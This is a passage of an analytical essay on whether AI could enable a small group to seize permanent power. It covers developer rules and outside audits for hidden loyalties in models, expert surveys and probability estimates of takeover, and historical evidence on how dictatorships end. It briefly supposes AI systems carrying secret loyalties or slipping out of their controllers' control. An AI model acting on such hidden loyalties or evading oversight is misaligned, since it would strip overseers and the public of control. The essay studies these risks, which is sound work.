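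A company can enforce such rules on ordinary users by training its models to refuse, monitoring use and closing accounts. Training makes refusal likely but not certain. The rules constrain the company's leaders much less, because leaders can rewrite them or have a different model trained without them. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic has even less control over government use. The version of Claude built for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring software cannot intervene.

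The Washington ruling could also make developers more reluctant to write strong rules. A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders has to judge which orders are illegitimate, so a commander can never be certain it will obey. The majority held that such uncertainty can justify excluding a supplier, even one that meant no harm.

Outside auditors can test whether a model follows its developer's rules and look for hidden loyalties. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can publish a warning if their agreement allows it, but they cannot stop a release unless a law or contract gives them that authority. They also need records of how executives and staff use the company's systems, because testing the model alone would not reveal that someone in the company was using it to plan a coup.

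On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company that broke it would risk little more than embarrassment and the president's displeasure. It may still help if it makes audits routine before Congress requires them. But it offers no protection against a president who misuses AI, because Trump said he would appoint the person who oversees it.

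## Expert surveys and probability estimates

Ownership records and court rulings can show who controls AI today, but estimating the chance that this control becomes extreme and permanent requires judgement. Most surveys measure only how worried experts are about a danger, which can differ from how likely they think it is and whether they think humanity could recover from it. An expert may worry a great deal about deepfakes because they are already common, yet expect society to cope with them. Another may put the chance of a permanent dictatorship at 2% and still consider it the most important problem in the world.

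### What AI researchers worry about

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% of them, or 2,778 people, replied. The results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One set of questions described eleven possible developments and asked whether each deserved no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

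| Development | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens inequality by benefiting certain individuals disproportionately | 71% |

Worry about information and power is therefore common among people who build AI. But the question combines how likely a development is with how bad it would be. Two of the four developments were already happening in 2023, so respondents could be concerned about them without making a forecast. A researcher who thought cameras were making China's government somewhat harsher and one who expected a permanent world tyranny could both have chosen "extreme".

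*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 66% were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 70% of the experts. The experts were much more optimistic than the public on many other questions, so their concern here does not just reflect general pessimism.

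### A European panel

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European AI policy about risks to democratic societies. The specialists named concentration of power most often (55%), followed by disinformation (46%), algorithmic discrimination (41%) and economic disruption (32%). The percentages total well over 100%, so panellists could evidently name more than one risk.

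The researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024, and the percentages come from the 22 who answered the first round. These were eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, five officials of the European Commission and Parliament, and two people from industry. Concentration of power therefore led disinformation by about twelve votes to ten. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of European experts, the true share worried about concentration could have been from about 35% to 73%.

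The study was a Policy Delphi, which is meant to bring out disagreements. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then reconsider their own, often until they converge. Ojanen and colleagues instead used their second round for new questions about particular policies, and seven of its 19 respondents had not taken part in the first. The 55% and 46% are therefore initial answers that nobody revised after hearing the others' reasons.

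The panel probably also took "concentration of power" to mean something milder than rule by a clique. One of its top two emerging issues was the concentration of power in a few major companies, and the other was chips, data centres and the energy and water they use. Several panellists wrote that they worried more about near-term and medium-term harm to society than about long-term existential risk. At least half expected AI to pose significant risks within twenty years, but only 18% (four people) expected extreme ones. The study therefore supports the claim that informed Europeans see concentrated power as a danger to democracy, but is some evidence against the claim that they see it as an existential risk.

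Ojanen and colleagues asked panellists separately which policies were desirable and which were probable, and the answers diverged. For example, panellists wanted citizens to have more say in governing AI but doubted that this would happen. Nobody has yet asked a large sample of experts separately how likely concentrated power is and how likely it is to be permanent.

### Extinction, disempowerment and the effect of wording

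Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities of an existential outcome, using several wordings that they randomly assigned to respondents. All the wordings concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
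| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than a disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimates were 10% and 5%, respectively. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in how they feel can move the median from 5% to 10%.

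Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that the median researcher's estimate doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. But the autumn 2023 survey alone produced both figures, so the apparent rise could reflect a difference in wording rather than growing alarm.

These answers also provide little information about rule by a few people. If a dozen people controlled the world's AI and everyone else had lost all influence, some respondents would say "the human species" had been disempowered because almost all humans had been, while others would disagree because humans would still be in charge.

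### An estimate of 23 per cent

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, does estimate this outcome directly. The essay, which Forethought, the organisation behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, carries in its newsletter, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

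The limit of 25 makes the claim more precise than most, though any limit would be arbitrary. A ruling committee of 24 would count and one of 30 would not, even if ordinary people could not tell the difference.

National leaders play a part in the routes that make up most of the 23%. nonplus gives the highest probabilities to two of these: an autocratic country gets ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, so the other routes account for roughly 15 points, or two-thirds of the total.

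nonplus gives company leaders acting alone a low figure mainly because they would have to get past their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government starts on the other side of that obstacle. He already commands police and soldiers, and an alliance with the leading company would give him the AI while removing the company's main opponent. An autocrat has fewer checks at home to overcome, but has to win a race abroad against democracies that host most of the chip supply chain.

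The Defense Department's break with Anthropic fits this reasoning fairly well, because the government could penalise one company and quickly sign with another. An ordinary defence contract is very different from a conspiracy, but the episode suggests that a president who wanted a corporate partner would not need any particular company's consent.

The low figure for companies is more doubtful if AI changes what governments can do. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. She compares AI to cars, which police need once criminals have them. Auditors may need AI to catch AI-run fraud, and every army may eventually depend wholly on AI to defend it against other armies' AI. If a government bought that protection from the company it needed to restrain, the company would partly control the government's means of stopping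 it. The danger would be greatest if a sudden acceleration in AI research put one company far ahead, because the top companies are now close together and a government can turn to a competitor.

Some people who deal with these companies also have less confidence in governments than nonplus does. Power concentration was a recurring theme in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The report cites George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, who said that governments often lack the power people think they have because corporations increasingly influence politics. This is one politician's experience, but it concerns the assumption behind the 8% estimate.

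### Guesses inside a model

nonplus says openly that the ranges around these figures are wide and that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. For the route through an autocracy, for example, one might guess the chance that an autocracy takes the lead, the chance that fewer than 25 people control its AI, and the chance that other countries then fail to resist. A formula turns those guesses into a probability for the route.

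Breaking the question up this way stops people from calling a route more likely than its own first step, and it lets a critic point to the number he would change. It also helps identify the questions whose answers would most change the result, which nonplus lists at the end of the essay. But the output contains no information beyond the guesses. If the author overestimates how willing leaders are to seize power, the estimate for every route that depends on such willingness will be too high, and averaging the model's output with another gut estimate by the same person will not remove the error.

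For these reasons, the ranking of the routes is more useful than the 23% total. Readers can judge whether presidents have an easier path than chief executives by looking at armies, laws and contracts, but there is no comparable evidence for choosing 23% over 10% or 40%.

### What a conditional probability leaves out

The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. To get the overall chance that fewer than 25 people take control, one also needs the chance *a* that both assumptions hold and the chance *r* of such control if either fails:

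overall chance = 0.23 × *a* + *r* × (1 − *a*).

If *r* is 5%, the overall chance is 14% when *a* is 50% and about 9% when *a* is 20%. People who think aligned superintelligence is unlikely can therefore accept everything nonplus writes about the routes and still reach a lower estimate.

Headlines often omit such conditions. For example, Christiano's 50% for an AI takeover can't be added to the 23% to get a 73% chance that humanity loses control to either machines or a clique. Christiano's estimate assumes development at full speed and covers worlds in which alignment fails, while nonplus assumes that alignment succeeds, so the two estimates mostly describe different futures.

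*New 80k problem profile*, however, records the complaint that human and AI takeovers may look alike at the time. A would-be dictator might wrongly believe that alignment was solved and that his AI was obeying him. An estimate that assumes solved alignment excludes that case, although people living through it might see the same arrests and broadcasts as in a human takeover.

A number can also change its meaning as people repeat it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Patel described his guest as giving a 1 in 3 chance, without a slowdown, that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is an estimate of what AI could do, not of whether anyone, human or machine, would attempt an overthrow and succeed. In the quoted passage, Christiano speaks only of "a reasonable chance" that AI will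 be much better than humans at almost everything in a year.

### Who gives the estimates

Few people study extreme power concentration full time. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI (the author's own organisation) as the main groups, plus some scattered work elsewhere. People usually join such groups because they already think the danger is large. Dean Ball writes that his team at OpenAI is founded on the idea that, in the long run, concentration of power is the largest and most serious category of risk, so someone who thought the danger negligible would be unlikely to apply. The specialists may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is large than if they had started out undecided.

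Specialists in AI risk form a small community and read and comment on one another's work, so five similar estimates from them may be little more informative than one. General AI researchers are more numerous and varied, but most are experts in making software work and have no special knowledge of coups, propaganda or constitutional law. Historians and political scientists who have that knowledge rarely appear in these surveys.

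Who replies can also bias a survey. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about AI-enabled tyranny. If 20% of the worried half and 10% of the others answer a survey, the response rate is 15%, the same as in the AI Impacts survey. But 100 of the 150 respondents are worried, so the survey's estimate is 67% when the true share is 50%. The bias could run the other way if worried people were tired of answering such questions. Researchers can check whether respondents differ from those who didn't reply in age, country or field, but it is much harder to check whether they differ in how worried they are.

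### The record so far

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, many forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave AI about a 9% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

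AI researchers' answers have also been unstable. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that this date had moved to 2047. When they asked the 2023 respondents about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Most estimates of extreme power concentration depend on when such machines arrive, so they are subject to this uncertainty as well as uncertainty about politics.

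In the same tournament, the median forecast of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and about 0.4% among the superforecasters. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The experts' forecasts about the olympiad were more accurate, but this gives only limited support to their view of extinction, because predicting when software will solve a type of problem is a different skill from predicting what governments and armies will do with it.

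Waiting for the outcome will not easily settle such disagreements either. Under the same assumptions, a sceptic might say 2% where nonplus says 23%. If aligned superintelligence arrives and no clique takes control, that result would favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.98 ÷ 0.77). A clique's success would favour nonplus by a factor of 11.5, but by then the forecast would be of little use. Forecasters could learn more by predicting earlier events, such as whether a government will have exclusive use of the most capable model in 2030, or whether an audit will find a secret loyalty in a deployed system. This would also give them a track record in forecasting the politics of AI, which hardly anyone has today.

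## Whether the harm would be existential

Dictators lose power sooner or later, and societies have usually recovered at least in part from the harm their dictators did. Rule by a few people would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted so long, or prevented so much, that humanity lost most of what it could otherwise have achieved. Anyone who expects AI to lead to this has to explain why the things that ended earlier tyrannies would not end this one.

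### The case for permanence

Before the current AI boom, the economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. In excerpts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao, and that Hitler's Reich lost a war within thirteen years. If totalitarian rule is bound to be brief, it hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk, but if those regimes were just unlucky, later ones could learn from their mistakes.

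Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes is succession, because a regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may make them doubt the system. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave no free countries to learn from. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5%, according to Econlib (2008), or about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. Caplan called his estimate a response to a question full of "complexity and guesswork".

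Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls the general outcome an unrecoverable dystopia and distinguishes three kinds by who wants it. In the first, a small group imposes it on everyone else. In the second, nobody wants it, but people can't coordinate to escape. In the third, most people want it because they are badly mistaken about what is good. These correspond fairly closely to concentrated control, weakened institutions and corrupted belief, although Ord's categories also cover causes other than AI.

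Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) how AI could make any of them last. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without distortion and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because each generation understands the founding documents a little differently, whereas AI systems could consult exact copies of the original goals and of the original minds that interpreted them.

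Digital storage helps a regime preserve its founding instructions because copies can correct one another. As an invented example, suppose a regime keeps several copies, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and each year the system restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted in the same year for this correction to fail, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. With 11 copies, at least six must be corrupted, and the chance falls to about 1 in 2 billion.

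The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden conceded that error correction does not help if a whole magnetic hard drive loses its magnetism, so a regime would have to keep moving its data to new equipment. Preserving the instructions also does not determine how they apply to new cases. A constitution written today would not mention most of what will exist in ten thousand years, and loyal systems with identical texts could still disagree about how to apply them.

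Finnveden and colleagues show how a regime with overwhelming power might keep its goals, but they leave open whether anyone will get that power or want to use it this way. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds other ways early choices could persist, including rulers who never die and the settlement of space, but its author is "not very confident" that they will occur. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

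### How dictatorships have ended

Records of past dictatorships show how rulers lose power, and therefore what AI would have to prevent to keep them in power. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24% and coups 10%.

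A dictator's death rarely brings down his regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left in any other way (ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*). Islam Karimov died in 2016 after ruling Uzbekistan for 25 years, and Good Authority called his death "remarkably unremarkable".

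This is consistent with Caplan. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but their new leaders killed far fewer people. A ruler's death therefore does less to threaten a dictatorship than to limit how long his worst policies last. AI could remove that limit if it kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, but his human successors would have to let it, and successors often gain by blaming their predecessor.

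Splits among the elite matter more than the 10% for coups suggests. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that visible quarrels at the top encourage people to protest, and that revolts usually succeed when the security forces refuse to protect the leader or step in to remove him. Loyal machines would not refuse, so AI could do more to prevent this way of losing power than any other. AI would not stop the remaining rulers from quarrelling. If a dozen people jointly controlled an automated army, each would have reason to fear that the others might lock him out. But a quarrel would probably leave power in even fewer hands, because no general or crowd could take advantage of it.

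Economic failure is a more complicated case. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) note in *New Data Set* that an influential earlier study found that economic crises did not destabilise dictatorships. But that study looked for transitions to democracy, so it missed the cases in which one dictatorship replaced another. AI might not prevent crises, since a ruler can misuse good information, but it could make them less dangerous to him. A government that needs neither workers nor soldiers can survive while its people go hungry, though it would still need electricity, chips and spare parts.

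Foreign armies have seldom removed long-serving dictators since the Cold War, Saddam Hussein being the main exception. But foreign rivals also contribute to the other ways dictators lose power, by sheltering dissidents, arming rebels and showing people how others live. AI would remove this pressure only if one regime dominated the world, or if all the powerful countries became dictatorships and agreed to leave one another alone. The argument that AI could make dictatorship permanent depends most heavily on this pressure ending, and past dictatorships offer the least evidence about that because none of them controlled the world.

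Even when an autocratic regime falls, another often replaces it. Among the 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues identified between 1946 and 2010, about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime. Over half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Iran, for example, had been autocratic for its entire independent history, under two very different regimes. Humanity could in principle lose its future to a long series of tyrannies, even if none of them were permanent. But each change of regime is another chance to escape, so tyranny is less likely to last through such a series than under a single regime that nobody can remove.

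### How secure a permanent regime would have to be

AI could make dictatorships much safer without making them permanent. Suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year:

| Yearly chance of falling | Average time in power | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | practically none |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |

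Halving or quartering the 4% risk in the first row would matter enormously to the people living under the regime, but the regime would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years. The risk would have to be about 40 times lower for the regime to have even a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. Facial recognition seems to have reduced protest in China, but by far less than a factor of 40.

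The yearly chance need not stay constant, however. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that the longer a dictator stays in office, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him. A regime that used its first secure decades to eliminate rivals and automate its defences might become less likely to fall each year. The table shows how large an improvement AI would have to make, but it does not rule out an improvement of that size.

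### Reasons to expect an end

No regime in history has lasted forever. This is good evidence about governments run by people, but weaker evidence about one that depended on machines, since many regimes failed partly because they needed human helpers. Machines can also fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures can be hard to understand or contain in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A world government run by millions of AI systems would be such a system. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that large software systems and organisations rot, because each adjustment to new conditions makes the next one harder.

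If people could no longer grow food or treat water without the regime's machines, the regime's collapse might kill most of them rather than free them. The unreliability of complex systems is therefore a reason to doubt that a tyranny would be permanent, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the harm would be.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that concentration of power does not by itself establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. One has to explain how the concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it would fail. Showing that the disempowerment is permanent requires still stronger evidence, because a society that has not recovered by some date might recover later, and a low estimated chance of recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible. By this standard, the records of who owns frontier AI support only the first steps of the argument.

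Proof that the harm is permanent is the right standard for judging whether a catastrophe has occurred, but it is too strict for deciding whether to prevent one, because there could be no proof until nobody was left to act on it. A government can reasonably act on a 5% chance that a change is irreversible, as it does when deciding whether to license a dam or a drug.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

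80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that for totalitarianism to become stable, a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. A version of this profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stable totalitarianism*, ranks the problem below the most urgent ones "because the path to stable totalitarianism involves multiple unlikely steps". Yet 80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest priority. This may be partly because its definition of extreme concentration does not require permanence, so reaching it would take fewer steps.

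An invented example shows how much the overall probability depends on the estimate for each step. Each figure is the chance that a step happens if the earlier ones have.

| Step | Each figure halved | First guess | Each figure doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace the people on whom rulers depend | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| A very small group uses it to control a leading state | 10% | 20% | 40% |
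| That group comes to dominate the rest of the world | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Its rule becomes practically impossible to reverse | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| All four | 0.06% | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The first guess gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9%. Doubling each figure multiplies the result by 16, to 14.4%. When nobody has any data, two people can easily differ by a factor of four on each step, and their answers then differ by a factor of 256. Almost none of the evidence available today could be used to determine whose answer is closer.

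Someone who thinks the two outer columns are equally likely to be right should average them, which gives a risk of about 7%, compared with the 0.9% or so that a sceptic might conclude. The large result raises the average far more than the small one lowers it. Uncertainty about the steps is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the risk, though it should make readers very wary of any particular number.

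The chain also describes only one route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits the total into two parts:

chance of existential loss = (chance of a catastrophe × chance of not recovering from it) + chance of existential loss without a catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment mostly belongs in the second part, because it may involve no coup, war or collapse. Showing that people would probably recover from any AI-enabled disaster would reduce the first part but not the second.

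### If AI is an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumptions behind the first step. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products and changing how organisations work, and argue that the last takes decades. They compare AI with the internet and electricity. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers. A change this slow would give courts, competitors and legislators time to respond.

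Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system that reasons better than people still needs permission, money and equipment to affect anything, and people can decide whether to provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a sudden loss of control, but they take concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press seriously, and think such problems become more important if AI is a normal technology.

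The argument about slow adoption works well for the economy as a whole but is weaker for a seizure of power, because a plotter needs to automate only a few organisations. Chinese police forces bought facial recognition systems within a few years, while many private firms were still deciding what to do with AI. A government can also order its army to adopt a technology that has no commercial demand.

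Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the 2026 experiment, a chatbot raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because participants gave only pennies, to a cause many of them probably liked. Nobody has shown that AI can persuade people to give up anything that matters to them.

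### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Another objection is that warnings about the end of humanity divert attention from harms AI is already causing. *Nature* made this objection in a 2023 editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. If attention is limited, people who worry about a permanent world tyranny may care less about a welfare office whose software wrongly cuts off payments.

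In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published their analysis plan in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it was already causing, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

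The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a reader has a fixed amount of worry to distribute. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because parliamentary committees have limited hearings and charities have limited budgets, so one cause can take time or money from another even if every voter cares about both. An experiment with headlines also cannot show the effect of years of coverage.

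The charge of distraction applies less to the dangers in this debate than to fears of rogue machines. Police surveillance, hidden changes to a chatbot's instructions and the ownership of chips are present problems, and most of the proposed remedies would help with them even if nothing worse happened. But constantly looking for one decisive seizure of power could still distract people from small losses that no single decision caused, which is also the complaint behind the idea of accumulative risk.

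### The remedy as a source of danger

If humanity's survival is at stake, almost any measure can seem justified, including the kind of central authority that makes lasting tyranny possible. Caplan warned in 2008 that using world government to handle global catastrophic risks could bring about totalitarianism, which he considered the greater danger. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related criticism of attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce as costs fall, reduce competition, and leave society dependent on a few systems whose failure would affect everyone.

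Critics often direct the charge at Bostrom, who has asked what would happen if somebody invented a weapon of mass destruction that individuals could make at home. He answered that global governance and comprehensive surveillance would protect against many such inventions. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticizes this argument. In an online debate about the essay, one of Bostrom's defenders replied that Bostrom also discusses the disadvantages of these measures, and that he presents the case for surveillance as only as strong as the probability that such inventions exist.

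The reply is fair to Bostrom but doesn't fully answer the worry, because a government that adopted his proposal could ignore his reservations. The Weimar politicians who centralised German radio meant to defend their republic, and Hitler took over the system within months. A better answer draws on the broad definition of existential risk, which includes permanent tyranny. Anyone who uses that definition and proposes a world authority to prevent extinction has to account for the chance that the authority itself becomes permanent and abusive, whereas someone who worries only about extinction can leave that chance out.

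### Access and control

The same conflict arises over who may use the most capable systems. As an invented example, suppose a system could help design a pathogen, and each group with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of using it that way or letting a thief do so. The chance of a disaster in a given year is about 0.1% if ten groups have access and about 63% if 10,000 do. Wide access would also help people who develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, but they might need years to respond to a weapon that took weeks to make.

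Central control does have advantages. 80,000 Hours presents the arguments that war between great powers would be less likely if one country held all the power, and that catastrophic misuse would be less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. It replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce these risks too, and that the struggle to become the single power could make countries more reckless. Both points seem right, and the second is particularly important because the benefits of a monopoly begin only after someone has won it.

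There are also options between one holder and everybody. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing capabilities widely when this is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as the US Congress and independent auditors. In the example above, ten holders pose little more risk of misuse than one, and they can watch one another. The first few independent holders may provide most of the protection against tyranny, while the last few thousand may add most of the danger of misuse. How many holders are enough depends on whether they are really independent, and ten agencies that answer to the same president would not be.

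Some proposals apply this idea to countries. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should happen if progress were so fast that the first project to build AGI became a world government in practice. It argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democracies instead of a company or a single state, so that the others could object if one of them became authoritarian. The arrangement would expire after a fixed period. Each country's share of the votes would also be fixed, because a country might otherwise outvote the rest by creating digital citizens.

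The proposal in Forethought's note would leave most of humanity without a vote. The note defends this partly by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to everyone adds only one or two. Most of the people left out would reject that way of counting. The note also warns that excluded countries might try to steal the project's models or attack it, and so recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises of independence. It is hard to see why a country would believe such a promise if it could do nothing when the coalition broke it.

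### Could a future under few rulers go well?

Some people who fear concentrated power accept that it might turn out tolerably. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons. If the rulers allowed it, AI could make most people materially far better off than the richest people are today. A ruler who could never lose power would have little practical reason to censor or torture anyone. And the people in charge might be unusually able and well-meaning, for example if they had taken power reluctantly to stop a reckless race.

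80,000 Hours does not find these reasons compelling. People willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and those who began with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them. Rulers can also be cruel when it serves no purpose. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, which did nothing to secure their rule. Even kind rulers would bring a narrow range of values to every decision. If the Romans had been able to make their moral views permanent, slavery might still be legal everywhere.

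Whether such a future would be an existential catastrophe depends on what people value. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rulers are benevolent and provide a future worth 90% of what a free humanity would have achieved, and a 40% chance that they make it worthless. The expected value is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the free future, a loss of 46%. Someone who expects the same behavior from the rulers, but thinks self-government is most of what makes a future good, might value the benevolent case at 30%, which raises the expected loss to 82%.

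### What matters without the label

Even if permanent tyranny proved impossible, AI-enabled dictatorship would still be among the worst things that could happen to the people who lived through it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that dictators who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years ruled for a median of 30 years in total, which is most of a working life. If a leader nobody could contradict caused a famine, the fall of his party a century later would not reduce the number of deaths. Courts that can overrule officials, several independent suppliers of AI, audits for hidden loyalties and legal limits on surveillance would be worth having for these reasons alone.

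Whether the harm would be existential matters when the proposed measures are drastic. Halting AI development for decades would delay medical treatments and leave many people poorer, and creating a world authority would carry its own danger. A risk of bad government for thirty years would probably not justify either measure, but a substantial risk of permanent bad government might. People who propose such measures therefore need to show why a regime would last, not only how it might begin.
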